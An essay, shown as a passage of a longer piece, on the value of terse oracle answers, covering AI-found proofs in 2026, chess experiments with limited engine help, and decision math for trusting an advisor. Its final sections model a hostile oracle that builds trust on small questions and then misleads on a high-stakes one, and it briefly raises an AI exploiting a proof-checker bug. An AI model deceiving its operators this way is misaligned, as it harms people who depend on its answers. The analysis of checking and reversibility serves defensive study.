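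Yudkowsky was willing to be persuaded. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a 2022 forum post, quotes him on whether an AI that only proved theorems could perform a "pivotal act", his term for something that would decisively improve humanity's chances with AI. He would drop other lines of research for this one if such an AI could do that without having to explain the theorems to people. Nobody had shown him a real theorem with that effect, so he imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about addition and prime factors. A fairly shallow system that had memorised vast numbers of proof patterns and searched through them might then find the proof, and he thought such a system could be much easier to build safely than a general AI.

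The post instead suggests using a mathematics AI to earn $100 billion or more from formally stated problems in finance, materials science, nuclear energy and other fields. The money would fund an international organisation that finds dangerous AI research and supports a ban on it. For comparison, the post puts the annual budgets of the NSA and the CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion. The AI could also attack widely used ciphers, which looks less far-fetched now that AI has found weaknesses in cryptography.

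A reader replied that this was really two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. The reader thought that convincing a billionaire or a government to pay seemed more likely to work. The post's author agreed, and noted that this could start immediately, without a mathematics AI. Another reader warned that people would try to steal an oracle worth that much.

The post does answer Bob directly. It argues that hardly anyone looks for theorems with valuable applications, because that takes a deep understanding of both mathematics and another field, and there is little profit in it until the AI exists. People could therefore prepare the statements in advance. But the post names no particular statement that would be worth a fortune, and most of the uses it describes need more than the oracle's answer of 1. For example, knowing that a cheaper reactor design exists would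 not tell an engineer how to build one.

### A "yes" for the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. It implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as possible.

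Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. His attempt at a version in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Reading it at five minutes a page would take ten years of full-time work. Mathematicians were therefore in much the same position as Alice, with a verified "yes" and no proof they could follow.

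The verification took about a day. By that evening, Sutherland (2026) had reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and independently written checkers accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the result the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

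They also had to establish that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, because a small change to a definition could have made it trivially true. They put the statement in a separate file that used only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and had two programs compare it with what Alpöge had proved. A formal proof can pass this comparison and still differ from the written proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's solution of a problem about fluids, where the Lean proof did not match the written argument.

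One of the checkers, con-leche, was only a few months old. Its creator explains in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug in Lean when it couldn't find a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to. Alice's design needs a verifier like con-leche, which comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

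### What the bare answer was worth

Mathematicians had widely assumed the hypothesis for decades, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, so the "yes" was no surprise. Someone who was already 99% sure that the hypothesis was true gained 0.014 bits from the answer.

Even so, mathematicians could use the answer immediately. Hundreds of papers and books had worked out what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and their theorems could now drop the "if", whether or not anyone understood the proof. In 1976, for instance, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis holds, then for every x of at least 2,657 the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than

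√x ln x / 8π.

For x = 10¹⁰⁰, where there are too many primes to ever count, this guarantees roughly the first 46 digits of the estimate. The guarantee had been conditional for fifty years before it was proved.

Outside mathematics, the answer changed very little. Alpöge also proved a more general version of the hypothesis, which guarantees that a fast test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976 never makes a mistake. But programmers had long used a randomised version whose risk of error they could make as small as they liked, and since 2002 they have had a reasonably fast test that does not depend on the hypothesis. Romero also thinks the proof has little immediate use beyond removing the condition from existing theorems.

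People learned more about AI than about prime numbers. Williams reports that a group of skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems. For someone who agreed with the forecasters, the news provided at least 3.3 bits of information, over two hundred times the 0.014 bits it provided about the hypothesis itself.

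*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky calling the hypothesis the warning sign that people had most often named in advance. He expected the methods to extend to anything one can definitely test, which unfortunately includes making AI better at building AI. Williams thinks the ability may instead be confined to abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Either way, when Bob asked how a proof would save the world, he overlooked that the ability to produce this one would reveal something important about the box.

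### What the proof added and what remained to explain

Alice's thermite would have left mathematicians with only the "yes". Because Alpöge released the code, they could start working out how the proof goes, and they made some progress within days. On the first day, Terence Tao wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the argument appeared to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of deep connections between number theory and other parts of mathematics.

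Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, began a guide to the proof with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The guide grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It is linked from his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), and it derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and some simpler estimates. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. Because the whole argument has been verified in Lean, a reader can be certain of the conclusion even though thirteen parts of the explanation are still missing.

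A shortened version of the Lean proof followed on 25 November. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge, has since given a talk on the proof to a crowd that barely fit in the lecture theatre. But *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the situation in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Williams thought it was too early to say whether the proof contained ideas that would help elsewhere.

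Tao compared the Riemann proof with two other results that Alpöge and his colleagues announced the same day, also with heavy use of AI. Both showed that the equations for an idealised fluid can break down in finite time, one for fluids without viscosity and the other for fluids with it. He ranked all three proofs by how "digested" they were. People could read the proof for fluids without viscosity. The proof for fluids with viscosity still needed to be written up properly, but its strategy was clear: use a computer to build an approximate solution, then prove that an exact one lies nearby. The Riemann proof was the least digested. All three had proofs in Lean, so they were almost equally certain and differed mainly in how well people understood them.

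A human proof can be readable but flawed. Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of Alessandro Masullo's own proof of the hypothesis, written without AI. Mathematicians could read it and learn from its ideas, but Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

### Five pages on invariant subspaces

Two weeks later, mathematicians faced a much shorter proof about linear transformations, the operations that matrices describe. In a complex space of finite dimension, every such transformation maps at least one line into itself. That line is an invariant subspace. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that mathematicians use such subspaces to break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces.

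In infinitely many dimensions there may be no such line. Consider the transformation that shifts an infinite list of numbers one place to the right and puts a zero in front:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) → (0, x₁, x₂, …).

It turns every list that begins with 0 into another such list, so those lists form an invariant subspace, although it maps no line into itself. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has an invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. A Hilbert space is a space with well-behaved lengths and angles.

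The answer is no. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a paper signed by Claude that constructs a transformation with no such subspace. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is five pages long and passed a machine check. The formal statement could again have been about a slightly different problem, because mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself traced every definition back to Mathlib, confirmed that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces, and ran the proof through three separate checkers.

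The bare answer was more informative here than for the Riemann hypothesis, because opinion was less settled. In 2023, Per Enflo, who had built one of the Banach-space counterexamples, posted a paper arguing that every transformation of a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. The "no" gave a full bit of information to anyone who had thought both answers equally likely, and it meant that people trying to prove a "yes" could stop.

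The paper also contains the transformation itself, which Claude built from stacked blocks that shift numbers along. Specialists can read its five pages in an afternoon, see which property of the example prevents it from having an invariant subspace, and try to change that property. If Alice's box had returned a 1, they would have learned that such a transformation exists but had no example to examine. They still have to find out which transformations have invariant subspaces. They already knew the answer for some large families, such as the compact operators, which always have them, but one counterexample doesn't settle the remaining cases.

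### Whether answers are what mathematicians want

In September 2026, before either proof, 25 Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major open problems, but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems "is only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new insight. People then simplified that insight over years of talks and discussion until a student could learn it from a textbook. They feared that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy fertile ground.

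Tao (2026) had given an example on the social network Mastodon eight days earlier. Whether the equations for a viscous fluid can break down matters little to weather forecasters, who know from experience what their models can and can't do. He thought the problem was valuable because of what people would have to invent to solve it, and he worried that an AI solution could spoil it as a source of further advances.

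Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of this but did not sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote out the cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125 → 7, 19, 37, 61 → 12, 18, 24 → 6, 6.

He found that *n*th powers always end in a constant row of *n*!, which is 6 for cubes. This didn't prove the theorem, but he understood the subject much better when he met it later at school. A yes-or-no answer to his original question would have taught him none of this.

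Gowers nevertheless rejects the idea that understanding is the right goal for everyone. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while for others it is the reverse. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both. Those who mainly want to solve problems would get at least part of what they want from an oracle's bare "yes".

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, so he sees a verified machine proof as one more tool. The conditional theorems about prime numbers benefited in this way, because they depended only on whether the hypothesis was true. But people can use a theorem as a tool only where someone has seen that its statement applies. The medallists care more about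 methods, which people can adapt to problems that the original statement doesn't cover.

Levent Doğan, in the other response, accepts the difference between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why, but blames universities for rewarding the number of results long before AI companies did. Some mathematicians want to change those rewards. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving mathematicians academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", much as they have had for proofs. In a lecture that McBurnett cites, Tao argued for less emphasis on being first and more on finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

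The 2026 results support Bob's view that choosing the question is much of the work, since AI answered questions that people had spent decades or centuries selecting. They also weaken his conclusion, because once a good statement exists, many people may be able to use a "yes" without reading the proof. Bob was right to worry about an oracle that writes its own theorems, but mathematicians can learn much more than one bit by studying a proof of a theorem they chose themselves.

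### When a "yes" is worth having

A bare "yes" is worth most when someone already has a plan that depends on it. Suppose engineers have written new software to control the pumps in a plant. It would save $1 million, but a fault could cause an accident costing $100 million. They think there is a 90% chance that the software meets its safety specification. Installing it without further evidence would have an expected result of

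0.9 × $1 million − 0.1 × $100 million = −$9.1 million,

so they keep the old system.

Now suppose they can ask Alice's box for a proof that the software meets the specification, and that the oracle can find one for 80% of the programs that meet it. They get a 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and install the software. If they get a 0, the chance of a fault rises to 36% and they keep the old system. The answer is worth 0.72 × $1 million = $720,000 to them, although it is at most one bit long and they never see the proof. A hostile oracle that refused to answer would leave them no worse off.

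The engineers would have no such use for a "yes" to the Riemann hypothesis, because they would do the same thing with or without it. The box also wouldn't help if they had no software to test or didn't know what it should do. And a valid proof covers only the requirements they wrote down. If they forgot to require that two valves never close together, the box could output a correct 1 for software that closes both at once.

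## A few engine moves in a game of chess

The engineers in that example knew when to consult the box because they had only one decision to make. A chess player makes about forty decisions in a game, and the few that determine the result are usually hard to recognize at the time. Chess programs, known as engines, are far stronger than any person. A player who may consult an engine only a few times per game has an excellent oracle but can get very little information from it.

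A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so naming one takes log₂ 35, or about 5 bits. The player usually learns less, because they would have ruled out most of those moves anyway. If they have correctly narrowed the choice to two moves, the engine's answer gives them at most 1 bit. The timing of a suggestion can also carry information. A helper who may interrupt a forty-move game once has forty moments to choose from, and that choice can convey up to another 5.3 bits.

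### One strong move at a random moment

People who cheat at chess often use an engine for only a few moves, since a whole game of excellent moves would give them away. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured the benefit of such help using versions of one engine, Stockfish, for all the players. White and Black both played at a nominal rating of 1500, roughly that of someone past the beginner stage. A helper playing at 3190, above the world champion, could choose a limited number of White's moves. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Each average score covers a million games and has a standard error below 0.001.

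The helper either picked its moments at random or followed one of two rules, which I will call the threshold rule and the waiting rule:

| Suggestions allowed per game | Random moments | Threshold rule | Waiting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested | not tested |

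A single suggestion at a random moment added nothing, although it came from the same very strong engine, and five added only 0.07 of a point per game. At most moments White's own move was probably about as good, or one side was already winning easily. A single suggestion added twice as much as five random ones under the threshold rule, and nearly three times as much under the waiting rule.

### Two rules for choosing the moment

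The threshold rule has three steps:

1. After each of Black's moves, the helper samples ten moves that a 1500-rated White might play and estimates White's average expected score after them.
2. It does the same for ten moves of its own.
3. If its own average is higher by at least a set threshold, it gives White the best of its ten moves. Otherwise White plays unaided.

The estimates start from Stockfish's forecast of wins, draws and losses. Keren adjusted them separately for each move number to match the 1500-rated players' results, because a lead at move 5 predicts the result less reliably than the same lead at move 30. With one suggestion available, the best threshold was 0.205, so the helper waits for a mistake that would lower White's expected score by about a fifth of a point.

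A fixed threshold doesn't account for how much of the game is left. Suppose White is about to make a mistake of size 0.15. At move 15, the helper should save its suggestion because White will probably make a bigger mistake later, but at move 50 this may be the last chance to use it. With a threshold of 0.205, the helper wouldn't make a suggestion in either case.

The waiting rule compares the two options directly. The helper intervenes in position *s* if

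U(s) ≥ V(s) + θ.

U(s), the value of information in game points, is the expected gain in the final score if White plays the engine's move now and then continues alone. V(s) is the expected gain from saving the suggestion for the best later opportunity, and θ is a margin that Keren tuned by trial. To estimate V, he trained a statistical model on 100,000 games. It used the move number and the estimates for the last few moves to predict the largest gain that came up later in each game. This target somewhat overestimates V, because a helper can't know at the time that an opportunity is the largest, but tuning θ can partly correct for it.

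Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem, in which one must accept or reject each opportunity before seeing the next. A smaller example shows why the standard should fall as the game goes on. Suppose four opportunities come one at a time, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. The helper should accept the fourth whatever it is worth, which gives 50 on average, so it should accept the third only if it is worth more than 50, the second only if more than 62.5, and the first only if more than about 69.5. This strategy averages 74. The best fixed threshold averages 70, a random choice averages 50, and someone who could see all four in advance would average 80.

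A helper with two suggestions must also consider that the first will change the position in which it uses the second. The two-suggestion version of the rule therefore evaluates each position on the assumption that a well-timed suggestion will follow. It scores 0.822, almost as high as the threshold rule with three suggestions.

Keren also tried a version with hindsight. Whenever the waiting rule called for a suggestion, the program played the game out twice, once with a suggestion at that point and once with a suggestion at the next opportunity instead, and kept the better result. This raised the score for one suggestion from 0.705 to 0.743. Some of the increase must be luck that no helper could predict, just as a gambler who could toss a coin twice and keep the better result would win 75% of the time without any skill.

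### Why each further suggestion adds less

Under the threshold rule, the first suggestion adds 0.141 to White's score, the second 0.106, the third 0.076 and the fourth 0.069. The gains shrink partly because the score can't exceed 1, so a White who is already winning has little left to gain. With three suggestions available, the helper used all three in only 44% of games. A helper that chooses well also tends to use a single suggestion on one of the worst mistakes, which leaves smaller ones for any extra suggestions.

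The best thresholds rise as the helper uses up its suggestions. With three suggestions, they are 0.133, 0.147 and 0.193. The helper can use the first on a fairly small mistake because it has two left, but should save the last for a larger one.

Finding these three numbers by playing real games took more than a month on a 32-core server. Keren then built a faster simulator that draws typical estimates for each move number from stored games, without playing chess. It adds the average gain that a suggestion had produced in similar situations. The thresholds it found for three suggestions scored 0.835 in real games, nearly the same as 0.838, and it needed only about eight hours to find four thresholds. With either method, the helper's good timing depends on experience of a huge number of similar games.

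### Who picks the moment

When the helper in this experiment decides whether to intervene, it already has a better move and a good idea of what White will play. A player who has to ask for help knows neither. They may notice that a position is complicated or feel unsure, but a blunder can look like the obvious move, and if they knew they were about to make one, they would look for another move. The score of 0.705 is therefore what a well-informed helper can achieve with one suggestion, and a player who had to decide when to ask would probably gain less.

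Strong players sometimes recognise when an engine's answer would help them. Goldowsky's *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* reports that the former world champion Viswanathan Anand estimated that one yes-or-no answer per game, about whether a sacrifice is sound, could be worth 150 rating points. Ken Regan, a computer scientist who develops tests for cheating, thought this estimate was reliable. In Anand's example, the player has already found the sacrifice and knows what to ask.

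The chess rating formula also predicts a score of 0.705 against an opponent rated 150 points lower, although about ten of the 150 points come from White's first-move advantage. The agreement with Anand's guess is probably a coincidence, because he was guessing about very strong players and a one-bit answer, whereas the simulation used weak players and suggestions of about five bits.

A helper may not need to name a move if they can signal when a strong one is available. ChessBase's *A history of cheating in chess (4)* describes a game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and Anand at Las Palmas in December 1996. On move 20 Kasparov thought for a long time about advancing his g-pawn, but he couldn't make it work and played something else, and the game ended in a draw. An engine in the press room had meanwhile shown that the pawn move won. Kasparov later said that if someone had signalled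 "now!" in that position, he would have worked out the move and played it.

ChessBase calls this a single bit of information. But if the signal could have come on any of about forty moves, its timing would have carried around five bits. Kasparov would have learned from it that a long search was worth the effort, which is useful to a player who can complete the search. A weaker player might have found nothing. Kasparov also spoke after seeing the winning line, so he may have overestimated how easily he would have found it.

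A player who knows that a helper will signal before any serious mistake can also take silence as evidence that their intended move is reasonable, and save time on the clock. White couldn't use this information in the simulation, because the weakened engine played the same way whether or not the helper had been silent. A person might therefore benefit from good timing in a way that the scores above don't measure.

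Researchers who train AI systems face the same question when one program teaches another and can give only a limited amount of advice. *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) distinguishes methods in which the teacher picks the moment, the student does, or both do. One rule for teachers, which *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes, is to give advice when the importance of a position,

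I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

exceeds a threshold. Q(s, a) is the teacher's estimate of how well things will go after action *a*, so the formula compares the best available action with the worst. This can waste advice. When an opponent has just captured a player's queen and the player can take back, a great deal depends on the choice, but almost anyone would find the right move. Keren's threshold rule avoids this by comparing the best move with the one that the player is likely to make.

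Timing also matters for human learners in areas other than chess. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested an algorithm that offered advice only when it was likely to help. In a large experiment, people made significantly better decisions with this algorithm than with advice that followed a fixed pattern.

### Moves that the player cannot follow up

A well-timed engine move isn't enough if the player doesn't know what to do next. An engine rates a move by assuming strong play afterwards, so its best move may be the start of a long sequence in which any mistake loses the advantage.

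Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated in bits how hard such a sequence is to follow. If the best move at some point is better than the second best by Δ, he takes the chance that a player finds it to be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)),

where Δ₀ is smaller for stronger players. He measures Δ in hundredths of a pawn and sets Δ₀ at 100 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. The difficulty of the whole sequence is −log₂ of the product of these chances, counting the opponent's moves as well, since the player has to foresee them.

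Suppose the best move is half a pawn better than the next best at each of eight turns, four for each side. A beginner has a 62% chance of finding each move but a 2% chance of finding all eight, so the sequence is 5.5 bits hard for a beginner. An expert has a 95% chance of finding all eight, which makes it 0.08 bits hard. The helper's suggestion supplies about 5 bits, and a beginner may still have to work out at least that much alone.

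In 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, the average difficulty for beginners stayed between 6 and 7 bits. Barthelemy suggests 4 bits as a manageable load and concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for anyone below expert level. But no beginners took part, and the result depends on the values he chose for Δ₀ and on a model that considers only the two best moves at each turn.

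An engine can allow for a partner's weaknesses. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024), teams of one strong and one weak program played each other, and a coin toss before every move decided which teammate would make it. The weak program, Maia, imitates people rated about 1100. One of the strong programs considered who might make the next two moves and chose the move that worked best on average. Its team scored 66.5% against a team whose strong program was Leela, a standard top engine, though the program scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess.

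Some of that success came from setting traps for the other team's weak player rather than from helping a partner. The benefit also shrank when the strong program had a less accurate model of its partner. Hamade and colleagues replaced the standard Maia with models of 23 individual players and gave the strong program only a generic model of someone with a similar rating, and its median score was 53.3%.

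Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, applied the idea to people. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how someone of a given rating would move and how the game would then turn out. They show that the best single intervention is the move with the highest expected result if the person plays the rest of the game as usual, which may differ from Stockfish's choice. Keren's helper used estimates fitted to weak players' results, which changed how much a lead was worth but kept Stockfish's ranking of the moves.

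In simulations where players received only a few suggestions, those suited to human play beat Stockfish's at every skill level. Narayanan and colleagues also tested the suggestions suited to human play with 20 people over 600 games. These suggestions significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players. They did as well as Stockfish's for high-skill players, who are presumably better at following up an engine's move.

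### What happened when people could ask for help

In a Spanish study, *La percepción de ajedrecistas expertos sobre las trampas en ajedrez online* (Sánchez García and Laíz Ibáñez, 2025), players had to decide for themselves when to use help. The participants were 24 men rated between 2100 and 2500, far above the level in the simulation. They formed twelve pairs, each with one player who had help and one who did not. Each pair played two games online, with ten minutes per player plus five seconds per move.

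Some of the helped players could use an engine throughout. The others could consult the researchers up to three times a game, as long as they had more than two minutes left, and received Stockfish's best move and its evaluation of the position. *Cheating in Online Chess (Part II)*, by Laiz Ibáñez and Sánchez García, reports that the players with unlimited help won every game except for one draw. Those limited to three consultations found the help useful but did not feel that it gave them a sizable advantage.

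The players trusted the engine completely. One misheard "f" as "e" in a move, said aloud that he doubted the move, and played it anyway. Others followed suggestions they would never have chosen in a real game. But they found a move "confusing" without the moves meant to follow it, and this sometimes made them nervous.

Most of these experts considered the evaluation more useful than the move. An evaluation to the nearest tenth of a pawn, between five pawns down and five pawns up, has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits, so it isn't necessarily a shorter message than the move. A player can also learn from it, as from Kasparov's "now!", that a position contains something worth looking for. Barthelemy concluded that evaluations often have little practical value, but he was concerned with players below expert level.

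Nobody had told the players whether their opponents also had help, and most suspected that they might. Some therefore saved their consultations and asked only when they felt that the opponent was getting the better position. By then, a player may already have made a mistake that a helper watching the game would have prevented.

### What happened when a helper picked the moment

The economist and grandmaster David Smerdon ran an experiment closer to the simulation, because the helpers watched the games and chose when to help. Von Hippel describes the design in *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*. Eight players rated from about 1700 to 2300 played a tournament of 56 games. Before each round, the organisers told some of them that they would receive help, and then sent them Stockfish's suggestions at moments that von Hippel and Smerdon judged critical.

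Players who got engine help made worse moves when they chose their own. As Pedro Pinhata reports in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*, Smerdon said that the engine's moves improved their games, but that they were distracted the rest of the time and felt a bit guilty. He doubts estimates of how many rating points a few suggestions would be worth, because they assume that the rest of a player's game stays the same. He allowed that cheats might get better with practice.

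The rules of the tournament may have added to the distraction. Players could lose 1.5 points if an opponent correctly accused them of getting help, more than they could gain by winning a game. They could decline a suggestion, and sometimes did to avoid suspicion. Someone with a legitimate adviser wouldn't have to worry about guilt or detection, so might be less distracted.

### Why the simulation and the players disagree

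The simulation's scores and the Spanish players' impressions may conflict less than they seem to. One suggestion under the waiting rule adds 0.19 of a point per game, or about one extra point in five games. Three suggestions under the threshold rule add 0.32. Someone who played only two games could easily miss a benefit of that size.

So few games couldn't have settled the matter either. If half of the twelve helped players had three consultations, that half played twelve games in total, and an average score over twelve games has a standard error of about 0.13. Sánchez García and Laíz Ibáñez also paired players at random. A player rated 2500 can expect to score 0.91 against one rated 2100 without any help, so uneven pairings could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the consultations. The researchers chose the sample to explore what expert players think, not to represent chess players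 in general.

There are also good reasons to expect people to gain less. The simulated White always followed the advice and never lost concentration because of it, and engines are better than people at turning an advantage into a win. Keren compared the 1500-rated engine with people of about the same rating on the website Lichess. From positions at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, the engine averaged 0.81 and the people 0.64. Over all the positions he compared, the difference averaged about 0.08. He subtracted this from the waiting rule's score to get a rough estimate that a person given one suggestion would score 0.63.

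That correction doesn't cover distraction or the difficulty of deciding when to ask. It also treats an engine set to 1500 as comparable to a person rated 1500. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*. Stockfish weakens its play by searching less deeply and adding a random bias that can favour a worse move, so its errors differ from a person's. When they played three strength settings against one another, the stronger settings won more, but the margins didn't fit a consistent rating scale. If people's mistakes are larger or easier to anticipate than the weakened engine's, a helper could benefit them more than 0.63 suggests.

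Practice might close some of the gap. The Spanish players all thought they would use their consultations much better after 200 or 300 games, and might adapt their style to make the most of them. None of these experiments had the same people play both with a helper who chose when to help and with consultations they had to request. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points per game between the two would take several hundred games of each kind.

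## One answer to a high-stakes question

A chess player allowed one engine move must decide when to use it, but someone facing a single large decision already knows when to ask, and a yes or no may be all they need. That one answer can be very valuable when the stakes are high, but an oracle that is trying to mislead can harm the operator more than honest advice could have helped.

### Choosing between two policies

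Suppose an operator has to choose between policy A and policy B. One of them will work, which is worth 100, and the other will achieve nothing. The operator thinks there is a 0.6 probability that A will work. Without advice they choose A, and their expected result is 0.6 × 100 = 60.

Now the operator asks an oracle that is right 90% of the time, whichever policy is better. If it names A, the probability that A is right rises to 93%. If it names B, the probability that B is right rises from 40% to 86%. The operator should follow the advice in both cases. They then choose correctly 90% of the time and expect 90, which makes the answer worth 30.

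It carries only about half a bit. The oracle names A 58% of the time, so by the formula for mutual information the answer provides

H(0.58) − H(0.9) = 0.98 − 0.47 = 0.51 bits,

where H(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability x. Other levels of accuracy give:

| Accuracy of the oracle | Information in the answer | Expected result | Gain from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
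| 50% | 0 bits | 60 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 60 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.11 bits | 70 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.27 bits | 80 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.51 bits | 90 | 30 |
| 100% | 0.97 bits | 100 | 40 |

At 60% accuracy, hearing "B" makes the two policies equally likely. Just below that, A is still the better bet after either answer, so the operator chooses A regardless. The answer still contains a little information, but it changes nothing. Someone who said "A" every time would also be right 60% of the time, and an oracle has to do better than that to be useful. (If the operator knew that the oracle was right less than 40% of the time, its answers would become useful again, because they could do the opposite.)

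If the right policy were worth 1 instead of 100, the operator would expect 0.6 without advice and 0.9 with it, so the same half a bit of information would be worth 0.3. If the right policy were worth $100 billion, that information would be worth $30 billion, and raising the oracle's accuracy from 90% to 95% would be worth another $5 billion. The operator might try to raise the accuracy by asking again, but this works only to the extent that the oracle's errors vary from one answer to the next.

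### An oracle that wants the wrong choice

Suppose instead that the oracle knows which policy is right and wants the operator to choose the wrong one. An operator who trusts it will always choose wrongly and get 0, 60 less than they would have expected without an oracle. A short list of permitted answers gives no protection here, because both "A" and "B" have to be on it.

The general limits follow directly. Let V be what the right policy is worth (not the value of information, as earlier), and let p be the probability that the operator would choose correctly alone. Their expected result without advice is pV. With advice it can't be more than V or less than 0, so

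gain ≤ V − pV = (1 − p)V,

loss ≤ pV − 0 = pV.

An oracle can help only when the operator would have been wrong, which has probability 1 − p, and can do harm only when they would have been right, which has probability p. With two policies to choose from, p is at least 1/2, so the possible loss is at least as large as the possible gain. The possible loss is 60 and the possible gain 40 in the example, compared with 99 and 1 for an operator who is already 99% sure.

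Whether to trust the oracle also depends on how likely it is to be hostile. Let t be the probability that it is honest, let q be its accuracy if so, and suppose that a hostile oracle always names the wrong policy. Following the advice then gives tqV on average, and ignoring it gives pV, so the operator should follow it only if

t > p/q.

In the example, the operator has to be more than two-thirds sure that the oracle is honest before following its answer. An operator who is 99% sure of their own choice should ignore a 90% accurate oracle even if they are certain it is honest. They should follow a perfectly accurate one only if they are more than 99% sure it is honest.

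A hostile oracle could also earn that trust on small questions and still do the operator net harm. Suppose it answers 100 of them correctly, each with stakes of 1 and the same 60–40 odds. The operator gains 40 in total. If they then trust it with a decision worth 100, it can make them lose 60.

### Checking the answer that changes the plan

The operator in this example would choose A without advice, so only the answer "B" can change what they do, for better or worse. The honest oracle names B correctly 36% of the time and wrongly 6% of the time, for a net gain of 36 − 6 = 30. The hostile one names B whenever A is right, for a loss of 60.

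It can therefore make sense to check only the answer "B". Suppose a study that would settle the matter costs 20, and there is a 10% chance that the oracle is hostile:

| What the operator does | Result if the oracle is honest | Result if it is hostile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the oracle and chooses A | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ignores the oracle and pays for the study | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Follows the oracle | 90 | 0 | 81 |
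| Pays for the study only if the oracle names B | 87.6 | 48 | 83.6 |

The last method does best on average because the operator pays for the study only when it might prevent a harmful change of plan. The hostile oracle can still do some damage by saying "A" when B is right, because the operator then skips the study that would have shown them their mistake.

Making the decision easier to reverse also reduces the harm a bad answer can do, though it makes a good answer less useful too. Suppose the operator will find out halfway through which policy is right, and can then switch to it and get half of its value. Their expected value is now 80 without advice, 100 with a perfect honest oracle and 50 with a hostile one. The largest possible gain from advice is 20 and the largest possible loss is 30, half of what they were before.

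### A password and a million bits

The operator above had only two options. The alignment researcher John Wentworth asked more generally how much extra control over the world someone can get by observing one more bit.

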